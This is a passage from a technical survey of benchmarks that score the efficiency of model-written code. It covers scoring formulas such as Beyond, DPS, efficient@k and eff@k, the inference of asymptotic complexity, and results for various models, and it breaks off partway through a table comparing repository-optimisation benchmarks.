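Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSEffi-Bench*, met this problem in a benchmark of 1,000 data science tasks. In the median task, the slowest correct solution took 14.5 times as long as the fastest, and in a tenth of the tasks it took at least 522 times as long. With the linear formula, 46.6% of the correct solutions scored above 0.95, which left little room to tell them apart. They therefore use logarithms:

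$$p_{\log} = \frac{\log r_{\max} - \log r}{\log r_{\max} - \log r_{\min}}$$

This lowered the median score to 0.74. In the example above, the 2-second program would score 0.70 instead of 0.89. The logarithmic version depends on the ratio between running times, so going from 1 second to 2 lowers the score as much as going from 5 to 10.

Both versions are sensitive to timing errors when all the solutions are about equally fast. If the human times range only from 20.0 to 20.5 milliseconds, a timing error of 0.1 milliseconds changes the linear score by 0.2. Such small differences may be common in Mercury, because Le and colleagues found a significant difference between its paired solutions in only 4.3% of the tasks.

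### The differential performance score: a rank among clusters

For EvalPerf, Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of small gaps by grouping solutions of similar speed. They sort the correct solutions to a task, which come from 21 models, from slowest to fastest by instruction count. They start a new cluster wherever the count drops by more than a threshold from one solution to the next. If the slower of the two executes t instructions, the threshold is

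$$20\% + \sqrt{\frac{10{,}000}{t}}$$

This comes to 20.3% for a billion instructions and 30% for a million. It is larger for short programs because their measurements vary more.

The slowest solution in each cluster then serves as that cluster's reference. Let t₁, …, tₘ be the costs of the m references from slowest to fastest, and let rᵢ be the share of all solutions that belong to the first i clusters. A new correct program with cost t gets the differential performance score

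$$\text{DPS} = \max\left(\{0\} \cup \{r_i : t_i > t\}\right)$$

A normalised version replaces rᵢ with i/m, so every cluster counts equally, however many solutions it contains.

Suppose ten known solutions form four clusters. Five take 10 seconds, three take 4 seconds, one takes 1 second and one takes 0.5 seconds. (EvalPerf would use instruction counts, but seconds are easier to follow.) A new program that takes 0.9 seconds beats the references for the three slowest clusters, which represent nine of the ten solutions. Its DPS is 90% and its normalised score is 75%. At 1.1 seconds it would score 80% and 50%. Speeding it up from 0.9 to 0.6 seconds would change neither score.

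The two versions can rank different models first. With the most favourable prompt for each model, GPT-4 Turbo had a DPS of 91.5% and DeepSeekCoder-6.7B had 89.9%, but their normalised scores were 79.9% and 81.4%. Liu and colleagues explain that GPT-4 Turbo's programs are faster than most others, while DeepSeekCoder's more often fall in the fastest clusters. Normalised scores tend to be lower because most model-written solutions are in the slower clusters.

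### efficient@k: beating the best reference

Peng and colleagues take a stricter approach in COFFE. Their score, efficient@k, uses the formula for pass@k, but a program counts as a success only if it is correct and executes fewer instructions than the best reference solution. If c_f of the n generated programs for a task meet both conditions, then

$$\text{efficient@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_f}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

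and the benchmark averages this over all tasks. Suppose a model writes ten programs, of which six are correct and two also beat the reference. Its pass@1 is 0.6 and its efficient@1 is 0.2. For k = 5, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

The score cannot exceed pass@k, and readers can interpret it as a probability. But each program only succeeds or fails, so one that executes 0.1% more instructions than the reference gets the same result as one that executes a thousand times as many, and a huge improvement scores no higher than a tiny one. If a model reproduces the reference solution exactly, the small remaining variation in instruction counts determines whether it succeeds.

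### eff@k and programs that time out

When a tester stops a program at the time limit, its true running time is unknown. It could be slightly above the limit, or infinite if the program is stuck in a loop. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored. The simplest way to handle it is to record the limit as the running time, but this makes the program look faster than it is.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, designed a score for ENAMEL that doesn't depend on the unknown time. Let t be the program's longest time on a group of tests, t* the reference solution's longest time on the same tests, and T the limit. A correct program scores

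$$f = \frac{\max(T - t,\, 0)}{T - t^*}$$

A program as fast as the reference scores 1, and one that reaches the limit scores 0, whatever its true running time. Suppose the reference takes 0.5 seconds, the limit is 1.0 second, and a model has written three correct programs. The table compares this score with a speedup calculated from the clipped time:

| Program's running time | Score f | Clipped speedup |
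|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 s | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Stopped at 1.0 s | 0 | 0.50 |

The clipped speedup gives the timed-out program half the credit of the expert's solution and nearly as much as the program that finished in 0.9 seconds. If the time limit were 5 seconds and the program still timed out, it would get 0.1, so its score depends on the limit the tester chooses. When Qiu and colleagues ranked models by clipped speedup, GPT-4 fell from second to fourth place, behind Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B.

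They define eff@k as the expected score of the best of k programs. As with pass@k, drawing just k programs would give an unstable estimate, so they generate n and average the best score over every possible selection of k. With the scores sorted from lowest, e₍₁₎, to highest, e₍ₙ₎, this average is

$$\widehat{\text{eff@}k} = \sum_{r=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{r-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, e_{(r)}$$

The fraction is the share of selections in which the r-th lowest score is the best one, since the other k − 1 programs must then come from the r − 1 below it. For the three programs in the table, eff@1 is the plain average, (0.8 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.33. For k = 2 there are three possible pairs. Two of them contain the program that scored 0.8, and the best score in the third is 0.2:

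$$\text{eff@}2 = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.8 = 0.60$$

If every score were 0 or 1, the formula would reduce to the one for pass@k. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, and that its variance is at most k/n times the variance from a single selection of k programs. For Llama 3 70B with 100 programs per task and k = 10, the standard deviation fell from 0.25 to 0.08, close to that bound. They calculate each fraction from the next one, starting with k/n for the highest score, because dividing huge binomial coefficients can cause numerical errors.

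If all the inputs were the same size, a limit this tight would give 0 to almost every program with a worse algorithm, however much worse it was. ENAMEL therefore has four levels of tests for each problem. Level 0 uses small inputs and checks correctness. Levels 1 to 3 use increasingly large inputs with the same time limit, which is twice the reference solution's longest time on any input in those three levels. If a program times out at one level, it scores 0 there and at every higher level. Levels 1 and 2 each count for 30% of the final score, and level 3 counts for 40%.

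One of the problems is to compute the n-th Fibonacci number. Plain recursion takes exponential time, so it passes only level 0, where n is at most 10. Computing the numbers one after another also passes level 1, where n goes up to 30, which is worth about 0.3. Two faster methods need only about log n steps. One passes level 2, where n reaches 9,000, and the other has a smaller constant factor and also passes level 3, where n reaches 10,000.

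The time limit and the weight of level 1 both affect the score. GPT-4 Turbo's eff@1 is 0.470 with the standard limit, 0.421 with a limit of 1.5 times the reference time, and 0.541 with a limit of 3.5 times. Raising the weight of level 1 from 1 to 5 (the standard is 3) raises the score from 0.428 to 0.498. Scores from different settings are therefore not comparable, although a looser limit would raise other models' scores too.

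### What the benchmarks found when they appeared

All four benchmarks date from 2024 or 2025, and their first results are for models that are now old. On Mercury, COFFE and ENAMEL, models were much better at writing correct programs than at writing fast ones. EvalPerf's score doesn't measure this gap, because it ranks programs against other model-written code.

In Mercury, the best of ten open models passed 65% of the tasks, but none reached a Beyond score of 50%. A model's pass rate and Beyond score would be equal only if every correct program matched the fastest human solution. In COFFE, the best pass@1 for single functions was 79.9%, and the best efficient@1 was 47.0%. For whole programs, the best scores were 90.8% and 46.5%. The whole-program pass@1 was high partly because Peng and colleagues chose problems that many of the models could solve.

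ENAMEL showed a similar gap. GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 0.831 but an eff@1 of 0.454. GPT-4 Turbo solved slightly fewer problems, with a pass@1 of 0.796, but had a higher eff@1 of 0.470. Part of the gap arises because eff@1 compares the generated code with reference solutions that a human expert designed and optimised for speed. HumanEval's own reference solutions, also written by people, had an eff@1 of only 0.455, about the same as GPT-4's.

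Qiu and colleagues looked separately at 20 problems that need an advanced algorithm and 75 that need careful implementation. ChatGPT solved 95% of the algorithmic problems correctly when given a hundred attempts, but its eff@100 on them was 0.483. Extra attempts helped much more on the implementation problems. Phind Code Llama's score rose from 0.351 with one attempt to 0.732 with a hundred, perhaps because random variation produced a fast version among many equivalent ones. The number of attempts also affects rankings. Across all problems, Llama 3 70B scored higher than Mixtral 8x22B with one attempt (0.438 against 0.407) but lower with a hundred (0.575 against 0.704).

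Larger models were not reliably more efficient:

- In ENAMEL, Code Llama's pass@1 rose steadily from 0.373 to 0.500 as the model grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its eff@1 was 0.247, 0.216, 0.268 and 0.264 for the four sizes.
- In Mercury, DeepSeek's models with 6.7 and 33 billion parameters had nearly the same Beyond score, 48.3% and 48.5%.
- In COFFE, Code Llama 34B had an efficient@1 of 40.4% on functions, and Llama 3.1 405B had 39.6%.
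- In EvalPerf, the larger model had the higher DPS in 7 of 12 pairs from the same family. In 4 pairs it was more than 1% worse.

EvalPerf compares each pair of models on the tasks that both solved, so its result isn't simply a side effect of larger models solving harder problems. The result tends to favour the larger models, so the evidence suggests that size brings a weak and irregular benefit.

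Asking for fast code made little difference either. Liu and colleagues found no consistent or noticeable improvement from such prompts. In ENAMEL, asking for "the most efficient algorithm" changed Llama 3 70B's eff@1 from 0.421 to 0.418 and Mixtral 8x22B's from 0.408 to 0.426. General training to follow instructions helped more, although it wasn't designed for speed. It raised DeepSeekCoder-6.7B's DPS by 19% and improved most of the other models Liu and colleagues tested.

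*EffiPair* (Hajizadeh and Jana, 2026) tested newer models on three of these benchmarks. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash had a Beyond score of 89.2% on Mercury, a normalised DPS of 81.5% on EvalPerf and an eff@1 of 0.564 on ENAMEL. GPT-5 mini's scores were almost the same, at 89.8%, 79.6% and 0.562. These models seem close to the fastest human solutions on Mercury but still far from the expert's on ENAMEL, even though both passed about 94% of ENAMEL's problems. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and inputs, but the scoring rules alone could produce a gap of this size.

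### The same programs under different rules

The table scores five generated programs against the ten solutions from the DPS example to show how much the scores depend on the scoring rule. The eff@k scores use the 0.5-second solution as the reference, a time limit of 1 second and a single level of tests.

| Generated program | Beyond | Beyond with logarithms | DPS | Counts for efficient@k | Score for eff@k |
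|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | 1.10 |
| 0.6 s | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 | No | 0.80 |
| 0.9 s | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 | No | 0.20 |
| 3 s | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.80 | No | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | Left out | No | 0 |

A model that always wrote the 0.9-second program would score very high on Beyond, high on DPS, low on eff@k and zero on efficient@k. Only eff@k gives extra credit for beating the best known solution, and ENAMEL's time limit keeps the eff@k score below 2.

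These scores all depend on the reference solutions, but in different ways. Beyond depends on the fastest and slowest solutions. Without the five 10-second solutions, the 3-second program's score would fall from 0.74 to 0.29. DPS depends on the whole set of solutions. Because models wrote the solutions in EvalPerf, a program with a high score is more efficient than most other model-written code, but not necessarily close to the best possible. DSEffi-Bench compares each program with one human solution per task and the correct programs of the 16 tested models, so adding a seventeenth model that writes very slow programs would raise the other models' scores.

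Efficient@k depends only on the best reference solution, which is usually faster when there are more solutions to choose from. COFFE has one reference solution for each function problem and an average of 67 for each whole-program problem. Peng and colleagues conclude that the whole programs models write are less efficient than the functions they write, but the larger number of references could explain at least part of the difference. Some of the function references are also weak. They come from HumanEval and MBPP, and in ENAMEL's tests, 34 of HumanEval's own solutions exceeded the time limit and 11 were wrong.

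Comparing running times with those of references removes hardware effects that change all running times by the same factor. Du and colleagues tested this by giving programs a quarter, half or all of a processor core, and the Beyond scores of two models stayed consistent. This is an easy test because a smaller share of the same type of core slows all programs by roughly the same factor. A different type of processor would be a harder test. EvalPerf and COFFE count instructions, which makes their scores steadier but leaves out gains from better use of the cache.

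How a score treats failed programs can matter more than any other part of its design. DPS leaves them out, so a model can score well even if it solves only a few tasks. StarCoder-3B, a small model, had a DPS of 80.3% on EvalPerf, although only 59.3% of its attempts passed. The instruction-tuned version of Code Llama 70B had a DPS of 79.2%, although 81.7% of its attempts passed. Liu and colleagues therefore base their main comparisons on tasks that both models solved. This is fairer, but each pair of models then has its own set of tasks, so the results don't produce a single ranking.

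The other scores count failures as 0, so they don't separate how often a model is correct from how fast its correct programs are. An eff@1 of 0.45 could come from a model that solves 45% of the problems as fast as the expert or from one that solves 90% of them with an average score of 0.5. Gong, Yu and colleagues report Beyond both for solved tasks only and with failures counted as 0. Kimi-K2.5 has the highest score of all 16 models on the tasks it solves, 73.6%, but it solves only 40.2% of the tasks. With failures counted as 0, its score is 29.6%, behind at least seven other models, and GPT-5.4 leads with 48.0%. A developer who tests every program and discards the failures may care more about the score on solved tasks, as long as the models solved similar tasks. The score that includes failures will matter more to someone who needs a working program on the first attempt.

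The scores also vary in their sensitivity to small differences in running time. With efficient@k and DPS, these differences matter only near a threshold, where a tiny change can move a program up or down a whole step. Beyond and eff@k change smoothly, but their sensitivity also varies. On ENAMEL's hardest tests, a program that takes 1.5 times as long as the reference can lose half its score. On the easier levels, the reference may need only a hundredth of the time limit, and a program that takes ten times as long as the reference then still scores 0.91.

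## Inferring asymptotic complexity from code and from measurements

Scores such as Beyond and eff@k compare running times on selected inputs. Asymptotic complexity also describes how running time grows on inputs larger than those tested, and it requires no reference solution. To credit a model for choosing an O(n) method over an O(n²) one, a tester must find the complexity of every generated program, and there are too many to analyze by hand.

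### Why no procedure works for every program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to complexity. Take any program P and write a second program, Q, that does the following for a given n:

```
run P for n steps
if P has stopped by then, do n * n steps of useless work
```

Q always stops. If P never stops, Q is linear, because it only does the n steps in the first line. If P stops after 5,000 steps, Q takes quadratic time for every n from 5,000 up. A procedure that could always tell linear programs from quadratic ones would therefore reveal whether P stops, which is impossible.

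*Learning based Methods for Code Runtime Complexity Prediction* (Sikka, Satya and colleagues, 2019) also appeals to the halting problem, and it cites Rice's theorem. The halting argument is safer, because Rice's theorem is about what a program computes, and two programs can compute the same thing at very different speeds.

The proof only rules out a procedure that is right about every program, and many programs are easy to analyze. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results in linear time, so its running time on n items is T(n) = 2T(n/2) + cn. A textbook rule called the master theorem gives the solution, O(n log n).

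There are two practical ways to infer the complexity of arbitrary code. One is to run the program on larger and larger inputs and find the curve that best fits the measurements. The other is to predict the complexity from the source code, using a trained classifier or a large language model. Both can be wrong, and measurements can never prove a growth rate. For example, a program whose running time is linear until the input size passes a trillion, and grows faster after that, will look linear at every size anyone is likely to test.

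### Doubling the input

The simplest measurement is to double the input and see how much longer the program takes. Suppose three programs each take 10 ms on 1,000 items:

| n | O(n) | O(n log n) | O(n²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 2,000 | 20 ms | 22.0 ms | 40 ms |
| 4,000 | 40 ms | 48.0 ms | 160 ms |
| 8,000 | 80 ms | 104.1 ms | 640 ms |

Over three successive doublings of n, the n log n program's running time grows by factors of 2.20, 2.18 and 2.17, only slightly more than the linear-time program's 2. Doubling the input size from n multiplies the n log n time by 2 × (1 + 1/log₂ n), which gets closer to 2 as n grows.

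The quadratic program is easy to tell from a linear one, but modest noise can hide the difference between n and n log n. If the first timing of the linear program is 5% too short and the second 5% too long, the time seems to grow by a factor of 2.21 instead of 2. Fixed overhead makes the n log n program look closer to linear. With 2 ms of start-up time added to every run, its factors become 2.00, 2.08 and 2.12.

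Measuring over a wider range of input sizes helps distinguish n log n from linear running time because the gap between them grows with size. At 8,000 items the n log n program takes 1.3 times as long as the linear one, and at three million it would take about 2.2 times as long.

### Fitting curves automatically

Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, automated this kind of measurement for Python. They used it to label 1,190,250 human solutions to 3,105 programming-contest problems with their time and memory complexity. Their framework works as follows:

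1. **Separate the arguments.** Contest programs read their input as one block of text. For each problem, a language model writes a short parser that splits the text into arguments, such as a number and a list, and can join them up again. The later steps use no language model.
2. **Enlarge the input.** Starting from one example, the framework enlarges each argument alone while holding the others fixed, then enlarges several together. Inputs grow to as much as 3,072 times their original size.
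3. **Run and measure.** Each run takes place in its own sandbox. The framework records running time with Python's profiler and peak memory with tracemalloc, and repeats each measurement ten times. For time, it normally keeps the shortest of the ten.
4. **Fit candidate curves.** It fits each candidate growth function to each set of measurements by non-negative least squares.
5. **Choose a class.** It picks the candidate with the smallest remaining error, after adding a penalty that favours simpler classes. It also drops terms that contribute almost nothing, so n² plus a tiny multiple of n becomes O(n²).
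6. **Combine the fits.** It merges the results for the separate and joint enlargements into one label. With two lists of lengths n and m, the joint runs help to show whether the costs add up, as in O(n + m), or multiply, as in O(n × m).

In its simplest form, step 4 takes the times tᵢ measured at sizes nᵢ and a candidate function f, and finds the a and b that minimise

$$\sum_i \bigl(t_i - a - b\,f(n_i)\bigr)^2, \qquad a \ge 0,\; b \ge 0$$

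The n log n times in the table show why the coefficients must not be negative. Without that restriction, the best-fitting straight line has a = −4.6 ms, which would mean a negative running time on an empty list. With a ≥ 0, the best line has a = 0 and b = 12.7 ms per thousand items. It is 27% too high at 1,000 items and 2% too low at 8,000, while the n log n curve fits exactly.

With the 2 ms overhead, the best-fitting line is never off by more than 9%. The n log n curve still fits exactly, but a little noise could now make O(n) the chosen class. The penalty for complicated classes adds to that risk, but it is needed because a candidate with more terms always fits at least as well as a simpler one it contains.

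### How reliable the labels are

In a human review of 125 samples each for running time and memory, the framework's labels matched the human labels for 84% of the time samples (confidence interval about 78% to 90%) and 82% of the memory samples. Chambon and colleagues had already removed unstable cases from the test sets that supplied these samples, so the unfiltered labels are probably less accurate. Before that filtering, repeated runs of the framework gave consistent labels in 91.9% of cases for running time and 89.1% for memory.

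Older automatic methods also have large gaps. Chambon and colleagues report that SPEED, which analyses source code without running it, found precise bounds for just over half of the loops its developers had encountered in practice. GuessCompx, which infers complexity by fitting measurements, was right between 38% and 99% of the time, depending on the algorithm.

Some disagreements with a human label may come from the Python interpreter. Chambon and colleagues give the example of a loop that builds a string one character at a time. The loop is usually linear because the standard interpreter can extend the string in place, though it looks quadratic because each addition seems to copy the whole string so far. Adding the line `t = s` inside the loop, which does no useful work, prevents the in-place extension and makes the loop quadratic. Conversely, removing the first item of a Python list requires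 the interpreter to shift every remaining item, even though it looks like a single step. Measurements include these effects, but someone reading the code has to know about them.

The framework can also fail to produce a label. For about 84% of problems, it fails on fewer than 30% of solutions, but for 4.5% of problems, it fails on more than 90%. Common causes are a faulty parser and unusual inputs, such as lists nested three deep. A working parser can also be too coarse. If it passes a graph with n points and m connections as a single argument, the framework can never return O(n + m).

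The range of input sizes matters much more than the number of repetitions. When Chambon and colleagues measured each size once instead of ten times, they used a tenth of the compute and still reproduced 96.6% of their time-complexity labels. When they kept all ten repetitions but enlarged inputs by a factor of at most 32, they used about the same reduced amount of compute but reproduced only 44.4% of the labels. Both percentages measure agreement with the framework's earlier labels, not with human ones.

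Large constant factors make a wide range of input sizes even more important. For example, a program might take 100·n + n²/1,000 steps. At 10,000 items the quadratic term is only 9% of the total, and doubling the input from 5,000 to 10,000 multiplies the steps by 2.10. A fit over these sizes could easily produce O(n) or O(n log n), because the quadratic term is the larger one only above 100,000 items.

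The labels are meant to describe the worst case, but the framework measures the code only on inputs it generates. Apart from noise and fitting errors, it can therefore underestimate the worst case but not overestimate it. For example, adding n numbers to a Python set normally takes linear time, but an attacker can make it take quadratic time by choosing numbers that all collide in the set's hash table. Enlarging an example input with random numbers will almost never produce such a list. A search for stress inputs might, and the framework's input generator can be replaced.

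### Predicting complexity from source code

A classifier can predict a program's complexity from its code without running it. Sikka and colleagues collected 932 Java programs from the contest site Codeforces and had two experts label each as O(1), O(log n), O(n), O(n log n) or O(n²). They then trained standard classifiers on counts of 14 features of the code, such as loops and calls to sorting functions. The best one, a random forest, was right 74.26% of the time, compared with about 41% for always answering O(n).

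The depth of nested loops was by far the most informative feature, giving an average accuracy of 66.31% across the classifiers on its own. This works for many contest programs, but a loop that visits every item has the same nesting depth as one that halves the remaining range at each step. The random forest reached 82.61% accuracy when choosing between O(1), O(n) and O(n²), but only 64.05% for O(1), O(log n) and O(n log n).

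Later datasets added more classes and languages. The 2022 version of CodeComplex has 3,803 Java programs in seven classes, including cubic time and a class for NP-hard problems. In *TASTY*, Moudgalya, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) added 1,410 C++ and 1,373 Python programs, labelled for both time and memory. They fine-tuned small language models to choose the class. The best, GraphCodeBERT, predicted time complexity correctly for 92.08% of the CodeComplex test programs, 78.29% of the C++ programs and 77.89% of the Python programs.

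The high accuracy didn't carry over to other data. When Moudgalya and colleagues trained GraphCodeBERT on the Java programs and tested it on the other two sets, its accuracy fell to 23.96% for Python and 18.22% for C++. Always answering O(n) would have been right about 55% of the time on either set. Accuracy fell partly because the language changed and partly because the complexity classes are about equally common in the Java set, while linear programs dominate the other two. Even so, a model that had learned to work out complexity should have done much better.

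Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, tested newer models on Python programs from CodeComplex. The models had no tools and had to choose one of the seven classes. The researchers also chained programs together, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next:

| Model | One program | Chain of 2 | Chain of 3 | Chain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.8% | 65.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
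| Kimi-K3 | 63.8% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Chains are harder because the model has to track how much data each program passes on. If the first program turns n items into n² items, a second program that sorts them takes O(n² log n) time instead of the usual O(n log n). A mistake about the amount of data affects every later step. Qwen3.5-9B, however, failed on chains because it nearly always ran out of time before giving an answer.

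Each score comes from only 80 tasks, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points and the order of the top two models is uncertain. GPT-5.6-Sol scores far below GraphCodeBERT's 92% on single programs, but GraphCodeBERT had trained on thousands of labelled programs from the same dataset, though in Java, and could learn the annotators' conventions. Such conventions can affect the answer; for example, Sikka and colleagues labelled O(n × m) programs as O(n²).

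### Prediction, generation and ranking in BigO(Bench)

BigO(Bench) uses problems that people have solved with programs of different complexity. This makes it harder to score well by recognising a problem and recalling the complexity of its best-known solution. The test set for time has 311 problems and 640 solutions, and there are three tasks:

- **Prediction:** given a problem and a human solution, the model names the solution's complexity.
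- **Generation:** given a problem and a required complexity, the model writes a program. The program has to pass the correctness tests, and the framework has to measure the required complexity.
- **Ranking:** the task is the same as generation, but the model also has to make the program as fast as it can within the required class. The framework compares the constant factor of its fitted curve with those of human solutions in that class.

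The main score for prediction and generation is All@1. For each problem, the model makes one attempt at every complexity class in the test set, and the problem counts as solved only if every attempt succeeds. All@1 is the average success rate over all problems. Chambon and colleagues estimate it from 20 attempts per class. They also report Pass@1, which scores each class separately, and Best@1, which counts only the most efficient class.

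Suppose a problem has one O(n) solution and one O(n²) solution. A model that always answers O(n) gets a Pass@1 of 50% and a Best@1 of 100% on this problem, but an All@1 of 0%. On the whole test set, always answering O(n) gets a Best@1 of 68.5%, close to the scores of real models, so the stricter All@1 is necessary.

The table shows time-complexity results for five of the 14 models, all from 2024 or 2025. The second column is the share of attempts that solve the problem when there is no complexity requirement.

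| Model | Solves problem | Prediction, All@1 | Generation, Best@1 | Generation, All@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1% | 41.4% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra | 80.0% | 41.1% | 51.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0% | 39.0% | 43.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 33.7% | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 33.1% | 30.2% | 4.3% |

Among the 14 models, the highest scores for time complexity were 41.4% for prediction and 6.5% for generation. For memory complexity, they were 15.1% and 5.6%. *CWM* (2025), which presents an open-weight model for research on code generation, reports that its model ranked second on the benchmark's public leaderboard for both time tasks but had weaker results for predicting memory complexity.

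Errors in the labels limit how high a model can score on prediction. Each problem has about two labelled solutions, and each label has an 84% chance of being right. If these errors are independent, a perfect model would match both labels on only about 71% of problems. The best model's score of 41.4% therefore understates how well it predicts complexity. The errors probably matter less for rankings, since all models are scored against the same labels. When Chambon and colleagues deliberately corrupted about 15% of the time-complexity labels, at most 2 of 45 pairs of models changed order.

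The generation score of 6.5% is harder to interpret because a correct program can fail for being faster than requested. In one example problem, the program must remove one of n line segments so that the overlap of the rest is as long as possible. When asked for an O(n log n) program, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B wrote a correct linear one, which counted as a failure even though adding an unnecessary sort would have made it pass.

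When the benchmark required a slower complexity class than the most efficient one, most of the failed programs were too fast (61% to 94%, depending on the model), and at most 12% were too slow. Nemotron-Ultra succeeded in 51.8% of attempts at the most efficient class but only 15.6% of attempts at slower ones.

Chambon and colleagues suggest that the models may be repeating memorised solutions instead of reasoning about complexity. The models may also have treated a faster program as a valid answer, since a linear program is by definition also O(n log n) and few users would object to the extra speed. In a side experiment, asking for big-Theta, which specifies the exact growth rate, raised the All@1 of another model, QwQ 32B, from 8.3% to 11.7%, but slightly lowered the score of Llama 3.3 70B. Misunderstanding the notation therefore explains only a small part of the failures.

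Best@1 is a more useful score than All@1 for anyone who wants efficient code. Nemotron-Ultra solved 80.0% of the problems without a complexity requirement and 51.8% when it had to reach the best complexity class. This drop is substantial, but much smaller than the drop to 6.1% on All@1.

A model's success at predicting complexity is also only weakly related to its success at generating code with a given complexity. Chambon and colleagues compared how often each of ten models succeeded at the two tasks for the same problem and complexity class. The correlations within each model were between 0.04 and 0.26, so a model that can name the complexity of a solution often can't write a solution with that complexity.

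In the ranking task, Qwen3 32B's programs had a lower constant factor than 44.0% of the human solutions in the same class, with failed tasks counted as 0. On tasks that six of the stronger models all solved, the figure was 79.6%. This comparison favours the models because it sets the best of 20 generated programs against every human solution, including the careless ones.

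## How efficient model-written code is in current evaluations

The benchmarks discussed so far mostly score short Python programs, and many of their published results are for models from 2024. Newer evaluations add other languages and larger software. In some, a model writes a contest program from scratch, while in others an agent has to speed up an existing library or scientific application without breaking it.

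### Contest problems in several languages

*EFFIBENCH-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares models with human experts in C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go as well as Python. It tests 26 models on 623 problems from five contest and exercise sites, favouring problems released after October 2023 because the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The baseline is the fastest expert solution collected for each problem and language. Where there was no human solution in a language, OpenAI's o3-mini translated one from another language, with instructions to keep the algorithm unchanged.

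A correct program scores the expert's running time divided by its own, up to a maximum of 1. A program that fails any test scores 0. Qwen3-32B had the highest average, 62.2%, which Qing and colleagues describe as around 62% of human efficiency. But Qwen3-32B solved only 70.4% of the problems, so it lost 29.6 points to failures and only 8.2 to slow programs. Dividing each model's score by its pass rate gives the average for its correct programs alone:

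| Model | Problems solved | Score | Score on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 62.2% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8% | 61.3% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.2% | 47.8% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 47.8% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 24.5% | 56% |

The last column covers a different set of problems for each model, so small differences in it mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems of the 26 models but lost more points to slow programs (31.6) than to failures (20.6).

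Models came closer to the experts in Python, Ruby and JavaScript than in Java, C++ and Go. DeepSeek-R1 solved about as many problems in Java as in Python, but it scored 52.2% in Java and 67.3% in Python. GPT-4o's correct programs averaged 78% in Python and 33% in C++. Qing and colleagues suggest that models may have learned better optimisation strategies for widely used scripting languages.

Start-up time may also contribute. If an interpreter takes 20 ms to start, and the expert's code then runs for 10 ms and the model's for 20 ms, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. In a language with almost no start-up time, the score would be 10/20, or 0.5. Start-up time can't be the whole explanation, because Java programs also start slowly and DeepSeek-R1 had its lowest score in Java.

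Models came much closer to the experts in peak memory than in running time. For both Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the memory score was about 95% of the pass rate. The baseline memory that every program in a language needs probably hides some differences here too, since BEST, which sets separate memory limits, found models especially weak at saving memory.

PerfArena, published by Rua and colleagues in November 2026, includes newer models. Across 9,455 correct programs in seven languages, GPT-6 Astra was the only one of 13 models that no other model significantly beat in running time, peak memory or energy use. The other models' programs took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's on LeetCode problems, and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on ten compute-heavy programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest LeetCode solutions in Python and PHP, and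 GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest in the other five languages. The model that cost the most per correct LeetCode solution was 2.6 times as expensive as GPT-6 Astra but didn't write faster code.

These gaps are probably wider than on ordinary LeetCode problems, because Rua and colleagues kept only the 33 problems at each difficulty level where slow and fast submissions by LeetCode users differed most. They chose these from 1,973 problems, after dropping those that ran too quickly to time reliably or showed too little difference between submissions.

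PerfArena ranks models against each other, so it doesn't show how far they are from human experts. Le and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Islam and colleagues on 298 LeetCode problems that all 20 tested models had solved. The reference solutions took 74.16 ms on average, compared with 75.64 ms for DeepSeek-V3's programs and 147.95 ms for GPT-4 Turbo's. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was within about 2% of the reference solutions on problems it could solve, although small test inputs can hide differences in efficiency.

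### Speeding up an existing codebase

In a repository task, an agent receives a working codebase and a slow workload, and must write a patch that speeds up the workload without breaking the correctness tests. Benchmark designers usually take these tasks from a project's history. They find a change an expert made to speed up the code, restore the code to just before that change, and keep the expert's change as the reference patch.

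The instructions for one such benchmark, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, tell the agent to explore the codebase, write a script that times the example workload, edit the code, then rebuild it and time it again. They also warn against optimising only for the inputs in the example.

Three benchmarks of this kind differ in what they time, which tasks they accept and how they score a patch:

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
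|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 from 10 projects | 140 from 9 projects | 498 from 9 projects |
| Workload | Generated performance tests, some of them hidden from the agent | The project's own unit tests | One hand-written script, which the agent sees |
| Validity rule for the reference patch | At least 1.2 times as fast on each selected test (1.1 for tasks with few tests) | A statistically supported gain of more than 5% | A gain of more than twice the standard deviation of the timings |
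| Score | Share of tasks with a correct patch that reaches 95% of the expert's speedup | Whether patches apply, whether they pass, and how much time they save | Harmonic mean of the agent's speedup divided by the expert's |

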